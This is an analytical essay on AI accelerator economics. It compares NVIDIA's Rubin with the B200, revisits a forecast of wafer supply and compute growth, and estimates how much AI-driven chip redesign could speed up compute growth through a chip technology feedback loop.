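Dean attributed a factor of 1.2 in Rubin's expected gain over the B200 to a larger silicon area, but that increase doesn't seem to have happened. NVIDIA describes Rubin as two compute dies at the reticle limit, and the B200 already had two dies of nearly that size. The finer node must therefore account for nearly all of the 1.6× increase in transistors, from 208 billion in the B200 to 336 billion in Rubin.

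NVIDIA rates Rubin at up to 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity, compared with 20,000 trillion for the B200. If the newer process node provides a 1.7× gain, as Dean estimates, and chip area grew by no more than 7%, other improvements contributed 1.4× to 1.5×, far more than the 1.1× he allowed for them. Design may therefore account for more of Rubin's gain than he expected.

But this test is generous, because Dean forecast 6,000 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, while NVIDIA's recent designs have improved most at four bits, as the B300 showed. A customer who can't use 4-bit numbers or sparsity should expect less from Rubin than its headline rating.

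Rubin's other specifications help explain Epoch AI's estimate of 2.2× for agentic work. Its memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second is 2.75 times the B300's, and its NVLink connections are twice as fast, but both chips have 288 gigabytes of memory. Workloads that must hold many long conversations in memory won't get the full benefit of the faster arithmetic.

### Why the wafer forecast failed

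Dean thought a wafer shortage very unlikely before 2028. AI accelerators had used at most 3% of TSMC's combined N5 and N3 output in 2023, and some of those lines had been running at as little as 70% of capacity. He calculated that even if AI's use of wafers doubled every year, it would reach only about 40% of capacity by 2027.

His total may still be about right. AI used roughly a tenth of advanced wafers in 2025, which is well within the forecast. But he treated N5 and N3 as one pool, which was a mistake because N3 ran short in 2026 while AI companies could still get N5 wafers.

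The error affects how much better designs contribute to compute growth. Dean expected limited wafer supplies to slow production growth after 2027, from 1.65× a year to about 1.25×. If chip efficiency kept improving by 1.35× a year, compute would then grow about 1.7× a year, and efficiency would account for 57% of that growth instead of 37%. Wafer supplies may already be limiting production of N3 chips, earlier than Dean expected, unless memory is the tighter limit.

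### A one-time gain of 50%

Suppose that a redesign gives every new accelerator 1.5 times the performance and needs no more wafers, packaging, memory or power. This is well above what Blackwell achieved at a fixed number format. If the compute sold grows 2.5× a year anyway, the industry would have reached the same output without the redesign after

*12 × ln 1.5 / ln 2.5 ≈ 5.3 months*

The redesign keeps output 50% higher than it would otherwise have been, which brings output forward by about five months. Sales in the first year after the switch are 3.75 times those of the year before (2.5 × 1.5). After that, they grow 2.5× a year, the same rate as without the redesign.

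The installed stock responds more slowly, because the redesign does nothing for chips that are already in data centres. If sales have been growing steadily at 2.5× a year and nobody retires old chips, then *t* years after the switch the stock is larger than it would have been by a factor of

*1 + 0.5 × (1 − 2.5^(−t))*

| Time since the switch | Rate of new sales | Installed stock | Time by which the stock is ahead |
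|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5× | 1.10× | 1.3 months |
| 6 months | 1.5× | 1.18× | 2.2 months |
| 1 year | 1.5× | 1.30× | 3.4 months |
| 2 years | 1.5× | 1.42× | 4.6 months |
| 3 years | 1.5× | 1.47× | 5.0 months |

Because the stock of AI chips is growing rapidly, a better design spreads through it faster than it would in an industry that mostly replaced worn-out equipment. After a year, new chips make up 60% of the stock.

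In practice, switching to a new chip design takes time. NVIDIA had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter, and in the following quarter Rubin systems brought in $20 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue, Tom's Hardware reported. During Google's transition, Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs rose about 65% in units between the second and third quarters of 2026 but doubled in computing power, because the average chip was about 20% more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips when they are delivered and notes that customers may need more time to install them.

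The same design gain saves more time when everything else grows slowly. If growth were 1.7× a year, as Dean's figures imply for the years after 2027, a 1.5× redesign would bring output forward by about nine months instead of five.

The existing trend of 2.5× a year already includes the redesigns that NVIDIA, Google and others have been releasing, so it would be a mistake to add the five months to it. An ordinary new design helps to keep that trend going. To raise the growth rate, designers would have to make consistently larger or more frequent improvements than they used to.

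### One developer's share

A frontier developer's compute depends on the world's total stock of chips and the developer's share of it. In Dean's forecast, the leading company's compute grows 3.4× a year because the total stock grows 2.25× and the company's share grows 1.5×. If that company were OpenAI, its share would rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to 20% at the end of 2027. The leading company would therefore gain as much every year from its growing share as the whole industry would gain once from the 1.5× redesign.

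OpenAI's computing power has been growing faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in both 2024 and 2025, and that more efficient hardware brought the growth in its computing power to about 4× a year. The global stock of computing power tripled in 2025, so OpenAI's share rose by about a third. Anthropic seems to be catching up. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its spending is growing 4× a year while OpenAI's grows 3×.

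For a company whose compute grows 4× a year, a 1.5× gain equals only about three and a half months of growth. But a company can't keep increasing its share of the world's compute for long. A developer with 20% of the total could at most quintuple its compute by taking everyone else's, and after that its compute could grow only as fast as the total.

A developer can also keep a good design to itself. If a company that buys 10% of the world's new compute made all its new chips 1.5 times as powerful, its supply of new compute would rise by 50%, but the world's would rise by only 5%. This helps explain why a developer such as OpenAI would pay to develop its own chip, even when the effect on total supply is small.

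### Could better chips speed up chip research?

All these calculations treat the design gain as a single event. It would matter much more if it led to further gains, with better chips running more AI engineers that then designed still better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, analyses this possibility. It calls this the chip technology feedback loop and distinguishes it from two others, one in which AI improves AI software and one in which AI helps to build more chip factories.

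Their chip technology loop is broader than chip design because it includes research on manufacturing processes. It has longer delays than the software loop, since manufacturers have to make the better chips before anyone can use them for research. Unlike the production loop, though, it doesn't have to wait for new factories.

Whether such a loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research. Suppose that chip performance doubles *r* times each time the total research ever done on chips doubles, and that AI does the research, so doubling performance also doubles the speed of research. Each doubling of performance then takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1, doublings come at a steady pace. If *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last. If *r* is 5, each takes only 57% as long, so if the first doubling took two years, the second would take 14 months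 and the third eight.

Davidson and colleagues think each of the three loops could accelerate by itself, which means they put *r* for chip technology above 1. The history of Moore's law gives some support for a value of about 5. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that the research effort behind Moore's law grew about 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or a little over four doublings. Over the same period, the number of transistors per chip doubled about 21 times, or roughly once every two years, which is about five doublings for each doubling of research effort.

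Forethought estimates that there is room for about a 100-fold improvement within the current chip paradigm and about a million-fold improvement in all. A 100-fold improvement equals about five years of growth at 2.5× a year, and a million-fold improvement equals about 15 years.

### What remains if the factories and the node stay fixed

Most of the evidence for a strong chip technology loop doesn't apply when the node can't change. The value of 5 for *r* describes the number of transistors on a chip, which rose mainly because engineers made transistors smaller. It doesn't measure how much more a designer can do with transistors of a given size.

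Comparing Blackwell with Hopper gives a crude estimate of *r* for design alone. Blackwell's peak performance per square millimetre was 15 to 28% higher. For *r* to exceed 1, the total relevant research ever done must have grown by a smaller percentage than that in the roughly two years between the generations. If NVIDIA's designers had worked at a constant rate for the previous ten years, those two years would have added 20% to the total. They would have added more if the number of designers had been growing, as seems likely. So *r* for peak performance on a fixed node is probably around 1 or below.

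The answer is different for agentic inference, where the GB300 has about four times the H200's capacity per square millimetre on Li's index. The total amount of research surely didn't quadruple in the same period. But much of the gain came from extra memory and larger racks, and part of it was a one-time gain from fixing a bottleneck that Hopper had on very large models.

There is also less room for improvement. Narrower number formats could raise output by at most another factor of 4, and perfect yield could raise it by a factor of about 1.7 for the B200's dies. Together they would give less than a factor of 7, or about two years of growth at the current rate, and only if one-bit arithmetic is good enough for frontier models. Chips built around a single model, such as Exstill's proposal, could go further on the tasks they suit. Reducing the energy and time spent on moving data could also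 add a lot of useful work without raising peak throughput. Still, a factor of 100 from logic design alone looks out of reach on a fixed node.

### How fast could a design loop run?

AI can raise the growth rate by shortening design projects, even without feedback from better chips. The table uses the earlier estimates of how much sooner a project would finish. It assumes that each redesign still gives 15 to 28% more compute per wafer, as Blackwell did, and that everything else keeps growing at its current rate.

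| Engineering speed | Time between redesigns | Design gain per year | Total growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 24 months | 1.07–1.13× | 2.5× |
| Twice as fast | 16 months | 1.11–1.20× | 2.6–2.7× |
| Ten times as fast | 10 months | 1.18–1.35× | 2.8–3.0× |
| Engineering takes no time | 8 months | 1.23–1.45× | 2.9–3.2× |

Even in the last row, where only the eight months between tape-out and sale remain, growth rises from 2.5× a year to about 3×. That would be a large change for the industry, which after three years would be producing between 1.5 and 2.1 times as much new compute per year as it otherwise would. But growth would not be explosive, and the increase would last only until designers ran out of improvements of this size.

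People who expect a faster loop can object that the eight-month delay doesn't limit how often new designs appear. A company could tape out a new design every month and have many in the factory at once. Its simulations would have to be good enough for each design to build on the previous one before anyone had tested that chip. AI makes this more plausible because agents can write a circuit, simulate it and try again without waiting for a manufactured chip. With enough AI labour, a company could also design separate chips for many tasks that are now too small to justify the engineering.

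However, producing new designs more often doesn't increase the total gain available. If that total is a factor of 7, twelve designs a year will only reach it sooner than one design every two years. Each tape-out also needs its own set of masks, and a company that divides its wafers among twelve designs must spread the cost of each set over fewer wafers.

Over short periods, better chips designed by AI agents add little to the compute available for running more of those agents. Suppose the agents find a redesign that gives 28% more compute per wafer. The new chips take about eight months to reach customers, and a year after that the installed stock of compute is only about 17% larger than it would have been. If the agents got a proportional share of the gain, they would have 17% more compute to work with almost two years after they started. Ordinary growth would have multiplied the world's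 compute about fivefold over the same period. Better AI software and more factories would therefore increase the number of AI chip designers much more than the redesigned chips would.

Dean reached a similar conclusion in a scenario that otherwise assumes very fast progress. In his forecast, leading AI companies automate the design of specialised chips, mostly for inference, in 2027, but use most of their automated research for other things. He raised the average performance density of that year's chips from 2.2 times the H100's to 2.4 times, a 9% increase. At the current growth rate of 2.5× a year, AI compute grows by that much in about five weeks.
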